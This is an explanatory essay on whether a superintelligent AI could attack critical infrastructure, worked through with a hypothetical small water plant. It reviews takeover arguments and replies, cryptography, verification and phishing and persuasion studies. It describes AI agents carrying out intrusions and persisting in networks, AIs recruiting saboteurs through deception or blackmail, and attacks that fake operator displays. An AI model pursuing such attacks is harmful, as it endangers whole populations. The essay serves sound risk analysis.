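# Can a superintelligent AI hack critical infrastructure, and how far does skill at cyberattack grow with intelligence?

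## What an attack on critical infrastructure involves

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a population, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and hospitals. Computers run much of it. People in AI safety have long worried that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, could break into those computers and take full control of the machinery they run. How plausible this is depends partly on the AI and partly on how computers control pumps, valves and circuit breakers, which is hard to judge from experience with laptops and phones.

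### A small water plant

A water treatment plant might supply a town of a few thousand people. It draws water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine and pumps it to a storage tank on a hill. The office's information technology (IT) includes email, customer files, staff accounts and a billing server. The plant also has operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

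The basic piece of OT here is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors. One PLC reads the water level in the hill tank, compares it with a target and starts or stops the pump. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this arrangement as a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller computes the response, and an actuator (the valve or motor) carries it out. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process, and nobody has to watch it.

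Operators work one level up. A screen on the plant wall shows them the tank level and lets them change the target. Because the tank is some distance away, the plant also has supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that lets operators monitor and control equipment remotely. A SCADA server collects readings from each remote site at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and sends back new targets. An intruder would also be interested in the engineer's laptop, which holds the PLC's program, and the historian, a server that stores past measurements.

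A safety system is separate equipment that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. It has its own sensors and logic, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it too. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear sites have elaborate safety systems. The water plant might have only a stand-alone chlorine meter that cuts power to the dosing pump when the reading is too high. If an attacker took over the PLC and ordered ten times the usual dose, even this meter would stop the pump unless they had also disabled or bypassed it, and it has no network connection. Not every plant keeps safety and control equipment separate. Stouffer and colleagues describe modern designs in which the two exchange data, sometimes inside a single device.

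OT also stays in service longer than IT and is harder to update. Industrial equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for an office computer. The owner of an office computer can update it overnight, but the vendor and the plant both have to test an OT update, and staff then have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some of this equipment runs on operating systems that no vendor supports any more, and many older devices have no encryption or password protection at all. Isolation used to make up for some of these weaknesses, but much of it has gone because plants have adopted ordinary networks and operating systems so that managers can see production figures and engineers can log in from home.

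Intruders rely on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. At a plant that updates its controllers once every few years, a flaw that the vendor fixed long ago may be as useful to an attacker as a zero-day.

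### The two stages of an industrial attack

Industrial security firms use a model of such attacks from *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015). Assante had been chief security officer of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and Lee, a former US Air Force cyber officer, runs the industrial security company Dragos. Their model adds a second stage to a 2011 model of office intrusions by Lockheed Martin analysts, because the original ended roughly where the hard part of an industrial attack begins.

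Stage one is espionage. The attacker researches the target, chooses a route, gets in, sets up a channel for sending commands and then moves around the network collecting information. At the water plant, this might start with a doctored invoice that the billing clerk opens or with the clerk's stolen password. Assante and Lee count the misuse of a valid login as exploitation too. From the clerk's computer, the attacker looks for plant drawings, a backup of the PLC's program or a maintenance contractor's remote login. Much of this tends to be on the office network, but the attacker can also get it from a supplier. If a plant has connected its controllers directly to the internet, the attacker may not need stage one.

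In stage two the attacker builds something that acts on the process, tests it and delivers it. The attacker usually builds it elsewhere, using stolen files, so the plant's staff cannot notice. This work can take long enough to leave a considerable gap between the stages. Assante and Lee hold that reliable testing requires similar or identically configured equipment, which may mean buying the same controllers. The attacker often also delivers a second component that feeds operators false readings while the process goes wrong.

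Success in the first stage has not always led to the second. Assante and Lee give the example of Havex, malware that gathered data from thousands of sites around the world over at least three years. Its operators sent infected emails, planted malware on the websites of equipment vendors and tampered with the vendors' software installers, which engineers then carried into their own control networks. The website attacks relied on published exploits for known vulnerabilities. Havex was very successful by the standards of attacks on office networks, but as of 2015 Assante and Lee knew of no documented second-stage activity by its operators. The operators may have been capable of it and wanted only the data, since espionage, as the same paper points out, is often worth more to a state than destruction. Assante and Lee contrast Havex with Stuxnet, which went through both stages. Stuxnet reportedly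 destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and investigators believe it drew on years of collected data.

*On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017) better explains why the second stage is hard. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi built a test rig not much bigger than the imagined water plant, with a PLC, a local operator screen, a remote SCADA system and a historian, and worked through what an attacker would have to learn from each. By "process comprehension" they mean an understanding of the physical and computational components and characteristics that keep the service running safely. The copy of the PLC's program on an engineer's workstation had titles and comments showing, for example, that a certain memory location stood for valve 2. A copy taken from the PLC itself could lack these and show only bare addresses. No single device held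 all the information an attacker would need, and matching addresses to equipment was among the most time-consuming parts of the work.

The attacker also has to hide. Deleting the logs, as an intruder in an office network might, doesn't conceal a physical effect such as an overflowing tank. To keep staff on the rig from stepping in, an attacker would have had to falsify both the local screen and the remote display before touching the process, which roughly means understanding the plant well enough to fake its readings.

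Green and colleagues demonstrated this on one small rig, and they did not time anyone or compare attackers of different skill. They conclude only that targeted attacks might be out of reach for some malicious actors. Still, the demonstration helps show what an AI would change. Matching unlabelled addresses to valves across several sets of files takes tedious reading and inference, which a capable machine might do very quickly. But if nobody wrote down what a particular valve does, the attacker has to watch the plant run or find someone who works there.

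None of this protects the plant from cruder harm. Assante and Lee rate disabling a control system as significantly easier than manipulating a process as planned, and they warn that a stage one intruder can do it by accident, because scanning a control network for devices may interrupt communications or make a network card fail. Even in a deliberate attack, the intruder's software need not do the damage. When roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine lost power in December 2015, malware enabled the attack but did not cause the outage, according to the programme of the SANS Institute's *European ICS Security Summit* (2016).

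Dragos still sorts attackers by this model. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reports that Dragos moved a group it calls Voltzite up to stage two after the group tampered with engineering software, took configuration files and alarm data, and looked into which conditions would make a process shut down. On Dragos's reading of the evidence, the group was preparing for an attack, and causing a shutdown would be a further step. SANS Institute, which published the original model, says that in 2025 several groups were preparing for loss of control or destruction "even when nothing happened right away".

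### Four outcomes

Warnings about AI and infrastructure often don't distinguish between kinds of harm. In Axios' *The Big One*, a set of interviews with seven former senior officials and security experts, the former US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta worries that AI will help adversaries get deep into sensitive systems, cut the power and perhaps disable the backups too. Those are three separate achievements, and disabling the backups is much the hardest. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, describes a different case, in which a state that has already broken into food or water systems loses control of its AI agent and causes an outage nobody wanted. It helps to have fixed names for what an attacker has accomplished.

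| Outcome | At the water plant | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An intruder can read the plant's files or log in to its PLC | One working way in: a vulnerability, a stolen password or a device exposed to the internet |
| Disruption | Screens go blank or pumps stop, and staff run the plant by hand | Enough reach to block or break something, with little knowledge of the process |
| Chosen physical effect | The tank overflows, or the wrong dose of chlorine reaches the town, as the attacker intended | Knowledge of this particular process, a tested attack, and a way past the safety system and the staff |
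| Large lasting outage | Many towns go without water for weeks | Effects that spread or repeat across many sites, and damage that outlasts manual operation and repair |

The table runs roughly from easy to hard, but an attacker does not have to go through the rows in order. Stouffer and colleagues describe how losing the microwave links behind a power grid's SCADA system could take a large generator offline, then a substation, until the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches water treatment and fuel pipelines. They present this as a possible chain of events and do not estimate its probability. In this scenario, a disruption would lead to a wide outage without the attacker having to produce a precisely chosen effect along the way. Stouffer and colleagues also recommend that every operator plan to fall back from full automation to running the plant by hand, which could limit the damage.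 In the imagined town, this would mean that someone drives up the hill, reads the gauge and turns the valve.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could far exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists them as speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Each would give an attacker a different advantage.

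A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. It could read all the files stolen from the plant before the night shift ended, and respond to a defender's countermeasures almost immediately. The outside world would seem very slow to it, as the summary notes. This is inconvenient when attacking physical equipment, because the hill tank would still take just as many hours to fill.

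A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on work that splits into parallel pieces, such as searching for badly protected utilities. The commentator Hammer, citing the Environmental Protection Agency for the total, says the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. Ten thousand copies of a competent intruder could try many of them at once. It is less clear that ten thousand copies would understand one difficult plant much better than ten would. Readers of the Bostrom summary argued over a similar question, why major discoveries seem not to have kept pace with the number of scientists. Some blamed poor organisation and others thought the easy problems had run out, but nobody had evidence that could settle it.

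A quality superintelligence could think in ways that people in practice cannot, much as humans can think in ways that other animals cannot. It might work out from fragments what an unlabelled valve is for, or notice a way to damage a process that its designers never considered. Such overlooked attacks may exist, since Assante and Lee concede that the industrial security community does not fully understand what an attacker could do. Quality is the hardest of the three forms of superintelligence to reason about, because nobody knows what ten times the quality would mean in the way we know what ten times the speed means.

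Bostrom thought that any one of these forms could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks. But an attack that has to work before the defenders change their passwords depends more on what the AI can do directly.

To judge whether a superintelligent AI could hack critical infrastructure, we therefore need to ask which of the four outcomes it could reach and which of its advantages (speed, numbers or better thinking) would get it there. For example, an AI with an overwhelming advantage in numbers might get into thousands of water plants without knowing what the valves in any of them do.

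## The argument that intelligence would be enough, and the replies

Long before AI systems had much hacking ability, people argued that a superintelligence could hack almost anything. Most of them were writing about AI takeover in general and treated infrastructure as one of several things an AI might seize, so they discussed intelligence in far more detail than the workings of infrastructure.

### A better hacker than any human

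Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the idea its best-known form, a set of "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Besides hacking into software across the world, a superintelligence could manipulate people, build up wealth, develop weapons and make better plans than humans could imagine. Applied to infrastructure, the hacking part of the argument runs roughly like this:

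1. The software that runs infrastructure has many exploitable vulnerabilities.
2. Finding and exploiting them is intellectual work, so an AI that far outperforms people at intellectual work will far outperform them at this.
3. Whoever controls a plant's computers controls the plant.
4. So a superintelligence could make the plant do whatever it wants.

Old industrial equipment has many vulnerabilities, and there is little reason to think that human hackers are near the limit of skill at finding them. But control of a plant's computers doesn't guarantee control of its physical process. At the imagined water plant, an intruder with full control of the PLC still can't tamper with the stand-alone chlorine meter, and may not know which memory address opens which valve. Bostrom's superpower covers software, so it supports the claim that an AI could gain access and probably cause disruption. The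 claim that it could cause a chosen physical effect needs a further premise, that the AI could also work out how the process behaves. That isn't far-fetched, since reading stolen drawings is intellectual work too, but it only helps if the drawings contain what the attacker needs to know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think we can expect a superintelligent AI to defeat humanity without knowing how it would do so. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to a person playing a far stronger chess program, who can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. On this view, a chlorine meter without a network connection blocks only a route we have thought of, and a superintelligent AI could find others.

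That is a good reason not to treat any list of known obstacles as complete. But we can predict the winner at chess because chess leaves so much room for better play, and not every contest does. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from the research group AI Impacts, gives tic-tac-toe as a game that people already play almost perfectly, so a superintelligence would gain nothing over a careful adult. It adds that other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. An attack on a plant involves many tasks, and we have to examine the possible routes of attack because these tasks may differ in how much room they leave for better performance.

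### Hundreds of millions of ordinary hackers

Karnofsky doesn't think the danger depends on superhuman ability. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and takes estimates of the computation it needs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the AI takes about 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So whoever trained the AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, a workforce 5 to 10 percent the size of the world's working-age population. If these copies coordinated against us, he argues, we should worry as much as we would about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

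Even if each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be tens of millions of them, so the argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate. Karnofsky is less sure about computer security. He calls it his "general impression" that security holes are widespread, though he links to a list of serious breaches. He also writes of AIs that could "disable or control" most other people's equipment, which treats two quite different achievements as one.

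Having many copies of an AI would help greatly with disabling systems. Three hundred million copies would allow six thousand for each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. The extra copies would help much less with controlling one plant precisely, because all six thousand would be studying the same drawings and the same tank.

### Agents built as weapons

Dubber and Lazar (2025), two researchers at the Australian National University, argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that even today's models, combined with other software, come close to being enough. Their argument has three premises. First, AI tools can already carry out, or nearly carry out, every step but the last in Lockheed Martin's seven-step model of an intrusion. Second, states have reasons to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water,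 because threatening civilians gives them leverage, and competition will push them to field the agents before testing them properly. Third, an agent that had copied itself across the world's networks would be extremely hard to remove. They conclude that losing control of one could be catastrophic.

The step still missing in 2025 was "actions on objectives", in which the agent decides for itself what to do once it is inside. Dubber and Lazar call it the weakest link. They think the remaining work is to fit existing parts together, and they expect this to be solved as AI agents manage longer tasks. This may well be right for office networks. The gap matters more for infrastructure, because the seven steps leave out Assante and Lee's second stage. An agent that can do six of the seven can therefore carry out most of an office intrusion, but that doesn't cover the second stage.

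Their own example illustrates this. A state tells the agent to disrupt an election. The agent maps the electoral commission's network, breaks in and finds the server that holds the voter records. It learns from stolen documents that staff print the polling rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the server and its backups the day before printing. The timing is clever, but the attack doesn't require the agent to understand a physical process.

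Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that such agents would be too brittle to work unsupervised. Network traffic follows published protocols and each packet carries labels, so software can interpret it more easily than a robot can interpret a street. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt. The worms are strong evidence that unsupervised software can cause disruption, but neither needed information about what the machines it broke were for. An agent that did need such information could not learn what an unlabelled valve does from the labels on packets.

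The claim about persistence may matter more than they acknowledge. They concede that running one AI across scattered machines would make it slow and noisy, and guess that the engineering lags current capability by a few years. But if an agent became impossible to remove, it could observe a plant's process from inside its network for months and learn details that nobody wrote down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim. Its list of possible AI "superweapons" includes a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper suggests that an attacker might switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off together until the surges burned out transformers, which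 can take years to replace. An attacker might also tamper with sensor readings so that operators at a water plant missed contamination. The paper does not estimate how many thermostats the first attack would take or how protective equipment would respond.

One argument that intelligence would be enough is that attackers have the advantage against infrastructure. Plant operators leave known flaws unpatched for years, sometimes decades, and they have to deal with every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one. This is a familiar point in computer security, and it holds for getting into one network. The attacker has less of an advantage when the goal is comprehensive destruction, which requires succeeding at most of the plants that matter, at about the same time, against equipment that varies from site to site. Stopping the attack at even one plant preserves part of the infrastructure.

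States have had skilled hackers for decades and haven't destroyed one another's infrastructure. In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to human limits: how quickly analysts can develop targets, how many campaigns a team can run, and how soon it can replace a tool after using it. AI could lift all of these limits. The lead authors work for companies that sell AI security products, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but they acknowledge that cyber operations in the wars they review supported the main effort and were never sufficient alone. They also acknowledge that Russia's 2022 attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy did limited damage, which Ukraine quickly repaired. If staffing was the main problem, hundreds of millions of AI copies would solve it, but they would help less against a safety system that can't be reached from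 the network.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the framing of most of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI's power must increase too, because people can restrict what a system can access, monitor it, and build equipment that fails safely.

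The difference between logging in to a PLC and poisoning a town is a good example of the gap they have in mind. They also say of ordinary businesses that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so an AI has to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each organisation. The same applies to intruders. An intruder that had mastered one water plant would have a head start at the next but would still have to learn that plant's quirks.

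Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow change, though, is mostly about adoption, such as the years hospitals and regulators take to trust new software with important decisions. An intruder doesn't need a plant's permission to use AI against it. Slow adoption could even help the intruder, if the plant takes five years to approve an AI tool that would have spotted the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so they leave Dubber and Lazar's scenario largely unanswered. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post written in reply, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

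Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before an attacker arrives. They cite Google, which found more security problems after adding language models to its fuzzing tools (programs that feed software unusual inputs to see what breaks). Their view conflicts less with that of Hendrycks and colleagues than it seems to, because the two sides are mostly describing different software. Hendrycks and colleagues exempt programs that receive frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. Google can find a flaw in Chrome and send everyone the repair, while a plant has to wait much longer to repair a controller. AI could make the search for flaws much faster without shortening that wait, although whether defenders keep pace depends on more than patching.

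### Systems that nobody can predict

A different sceptical argument holds that some things would be impossible for any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson base it on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The standard example is the weather. Beyond about ten days ahead, forecasts from detailed simulations are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for that place.

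Heninger (2023) works through a smaller example, a pinball bouncing between disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about 5, so an initial error *e* grows to about *e* × 5^*n* after *n* collisions. After 12 collisions, an error the size of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, becomes 5^12, or roughly 244 million, times larger. It is then about 2.4 centimetres, comparable to the size of the disks. However clever the player is, the number of predictable bounces grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurement. Locating the ball a thousand times more precisely adds only about four predictable bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625.

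Few people dispute the mathematics, but it is doubtful that an attacker needs this kind of forecast. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that the more you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range predictions. Another, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would protect us.

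These replies are persuasive for a single plant. Engineers design plants to be predictable, and control loops correct small errors before they grow. An intruder who can read a tank's level and switch its pump can correct errors the same way, without forecasting the level a week ahead. Unpredictability would be a bigger problem for an attacker who gets one attempt and then loses contact, such as one who trips a generator and hopes the disturbance spreads.

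Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. They think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. This could make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone, though they treat this as an open question. They also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't, and statistics may be all an attacker needs. For example, someone who sends a fake invoice to thirty employees doesn't need to know which of them will open it.

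### People as a way in

An AI has no body, and some obstacles at a plant, such as the stand-alone chlorine meter, require someone to be physically present. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest offers of reward, and could earn the money for this by trading. Hendrycks and colleagues expect humanoid robots to become another option, since a capable AI could hack them.

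How plausible this is depends on what the person has to do. An employee can click a link without seeing any risk to himself. A contractor can also unknowingly help an attacker, as engineers did when they carried Havex into their own control networks inside software they trusted. An operator would be harder to persuade to disable a safety device, because he would know what he was doing and could go to prison for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had this harder kind of persuasion in mind when they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests.

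*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on AI persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

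| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, in a second experiment | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row helps explain the others. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, its lead disappeared. So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information faster, which looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than deeper insight into people. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

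This counts against the idea, which Narayanan and Kapoor had also suggested, that skilled humans are already close to the ceiling at persuasion. It doesn't refute their prediction about self-interest. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and they had already ruled out charity as a good test because people often give voluntarily. The results also apply poorly to a plant operator, who has training, colleagues to ask, a great deal to lose, and no reason to spend 14 minutes reading long messages from a stranger who wants him to bypass a chlorine meter.

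Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get a click or a password, is much closer to what an intruder does every day. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups drawn from 101 volunteers received different kinds of email. In the control group, 12 percent clicked the link, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails with some human help. If the groups were about equal, each had about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points between the AI and the experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an earlier experiment with 112 participants, in which 30 to 44 percent clicked on GPT-4's emails, against 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote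 by hand using a set of rules called the V-Triad. The control emails also did better in that experiment, at 19 to 28 percent, so the two results can't be read as a measured trend. Still, the 2024 result makes it hard to argue that convincing phishing needs a human expert.

Trained staff at a utility would presumably click less often than volunteers in a study, but the attacker may need only one click. Suppose training cuts the click rate to 5 percent and thirty people at the plant's office each receive a tailored email. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 percent. In practice, one suspicious clerk might warn the others, and email filters, browser protections and the operating system may still stop the attack even if someone clicks. Even so, an AI that writes as well as an expert at almost no cost could repeat this at every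 utility in the country. When it succeeded, it would usually gain access to the office network.

The same arithmetic works against an attacker who needs willing saboteurs. An AI with money might well find one operator angry or indebted enough to disable a safety system, as human spies and criminals could. To damage fifty plants this way, it would need fifty such people, all of whom kept quiet until the attack. If each had a 5 percent chance of telling somebody, the chance that none of them did would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent.

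## What computation, information and time rule out

No intelligence can accurately forecast a chaotic system far ahead, but an attacker who can watch a plant and correct errors seldom needs to. Cryptography, logic, missing information and slow machinery may impose other limits. Some of these limits are hard, meaning they hold for any mind, while others hold only because nobody has found a better method yet, and a superintelligence might find one.

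### Guessing a key

Suppose the water plant encrypts its link to the hill tank with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, and a random 128-bit key. The key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries them one by one will on average need half that number, 2^127, as Bernstein (2015) notes in a post on key sizes. At 10^18 guesses a second, the search takes

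2^127 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 5 trillion years.

A computer a million times faster would still need about 5 million years to guess the key. Intelligence doesn't help with the guessing itself, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right key.

The calculation assumes that the key is truly random and that no method beats guessing. Because either assumption can fail, Lenstra's *Key Lengths* treats key length as an upper limit on a system's security.

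The first assumption often fails when people choose the secret. A random password of eight lowercase letters has only 26^8 possibilities, about 209 billion. At the same speed, an attacker who has stolen a file to test guesses against could try every possible password in under a millionth of a second. At a login screen that accepts one guess a second, finding the password would take about 3,300 years on average. But people rarely pick random letters, so an attacker would try likely passwords first.

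The second assumption is a mathematical conjecture, and AI has begun to test it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of them on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Full AES, which remains unbroken, scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin it has. The model made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green says this attack needs 2^89 cipher operations, plus 2^105 encryptions of messages the attacker has chosen. At 10^18 a second, the operations would take about 20 years, and the encryptions, which the plant itself would have to perform, would take 1.3 million years.

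The other attack did more damage. It targeted HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove who sent a message. Breaking HAWK's smallest version should have taken about 2^64 operations, but the model's method cut this to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The model took about 60 hours to find a weakness that two years of expert review had missed. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the reason to use HAWK.

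Matthew Green explains why the two results differ so much. Designers deliberately make ciphers like AES messy so that they are hard to untangle. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, relies on problems with a neat mathematical structure, and too few people have studied those problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. He sees a lot of room for AI to make progress there.

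Later events support him. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their own switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate attack on some of the mathematics behind these newer standards. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), this attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A group of independent cryptographers nevertheless wrote, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026),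 that it was reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told AFP, in *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, that it would be "a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived intact.

The number of guesses needed to try every key is a hard limit, but we can only be as certain of a particular cipher's strength as we are of the mathematics behind it. Attackers seldom need to find out whether a cipher can be broken, because they can bypass it. Before Anthropic's model attacked the algorithms, it had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries where programmers had implemented sound algorithms badly. At the water plant, the engineer's laptop holds the key to the tank link, so an intruder on that laptop can use the link just as the engineer does.

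### Why no method finds every flaw

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to limit hacking. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is that some input makes the program open a valve without a password.

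A perfect checker for the valve flaw could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this in every case. For any program P, we could build a larger program that first runs P, sealed off from everything else, and opens the valve without a password if P finishes. The larger program has the flaw exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer for the larger program would also settle whether P finishes.

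A superintelligence running on a computer is itself a program, so it can't be a perfect checker either. But an intruder needs only one flaw in one program the plant uses, not a correct verdict on every possible program. An input that triggers the flaw is enough to show that it exists. Someone who tries inputs one after another will eventually find such an input if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for a defender who wants a guarantee that a program has no flaws than for an attacker.

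Rice's theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A PLC has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can be in. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

Experience with real software supports this. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, relays Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, though no theorem prevented people from finding it sooner.

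### What a proof of correctness guarantees

Rice's theorem still allows defenders to prove that one particular program is free of certain flaws. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, describes the proofs in *seL4* (2026). They show that the kernel's code meets a precise specification, and that a kernel meeting it can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. A further proof shows that the machine code the processor runs is a correct translation of the original code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

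If the assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel has no buffer overflows for even a superintelligence to find. A buffer overflow is a common flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the space set aside for it. On a controller built on seL4, an intruder who took over the program that serves status pages could not use such a flaw in the kernel to reach the program that runs the pump.

But the proofs rest on assumptions, which the project lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must behave as modelled. About 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (on one type of processor) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing, so a program might still leak a secret through how long its operations take. Heiser adds that the proofs currently cover only a single processor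 core, and that they fail if someone makes the hardware misbehave. Software alone can sometimes do this. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value.

One experiment shows both the strength and the limits of proving software correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested a file-compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct using the proof software Lean. The agent ran it on unusual inputs more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. It found no memory flaws in the verified code, though this doesn't prove that none exist. It did find two bugs in parts the proof didn't cover: a memory flaw in the underlying Lean software that every such program relies on, and a way to crash an unverified file-reading component.

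The software that checks proofs can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof checker Lean that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass as correct. seL4 relies mainly on a different checker, Isabelle/HOL, and seL4's developers think the proof's assumptions about hardware and low-level code are much more likely to cause trouble than a bug in the checker.

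The labour needed to prove software correct is a softer limit. The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, and Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. By that rule, a specification ten times as large would take about 1,100 person-years. AI could supply much of this labour, as the verified compression program suggests, so better AI may help defenders prove more software correct. Yet a proven kernel would still carry out a command to raise the chlorine dose if it came from a program with permission to send it, even if the person using that program had stolen the engineer's password.

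### Facts that an attacker has to obtain

Nobody can deduce a random key, and every plant has other facts that nobody can deduce, though with fewer possible values. Suppose a PLC has eight outputs, each wired to a different valve, and the attacker's copy of its program shows only the output addresses, not which valve each one controls. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match outputs to valves. If all are equally likely, any guess at the full matching has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being right, however intelligent the attacker is.

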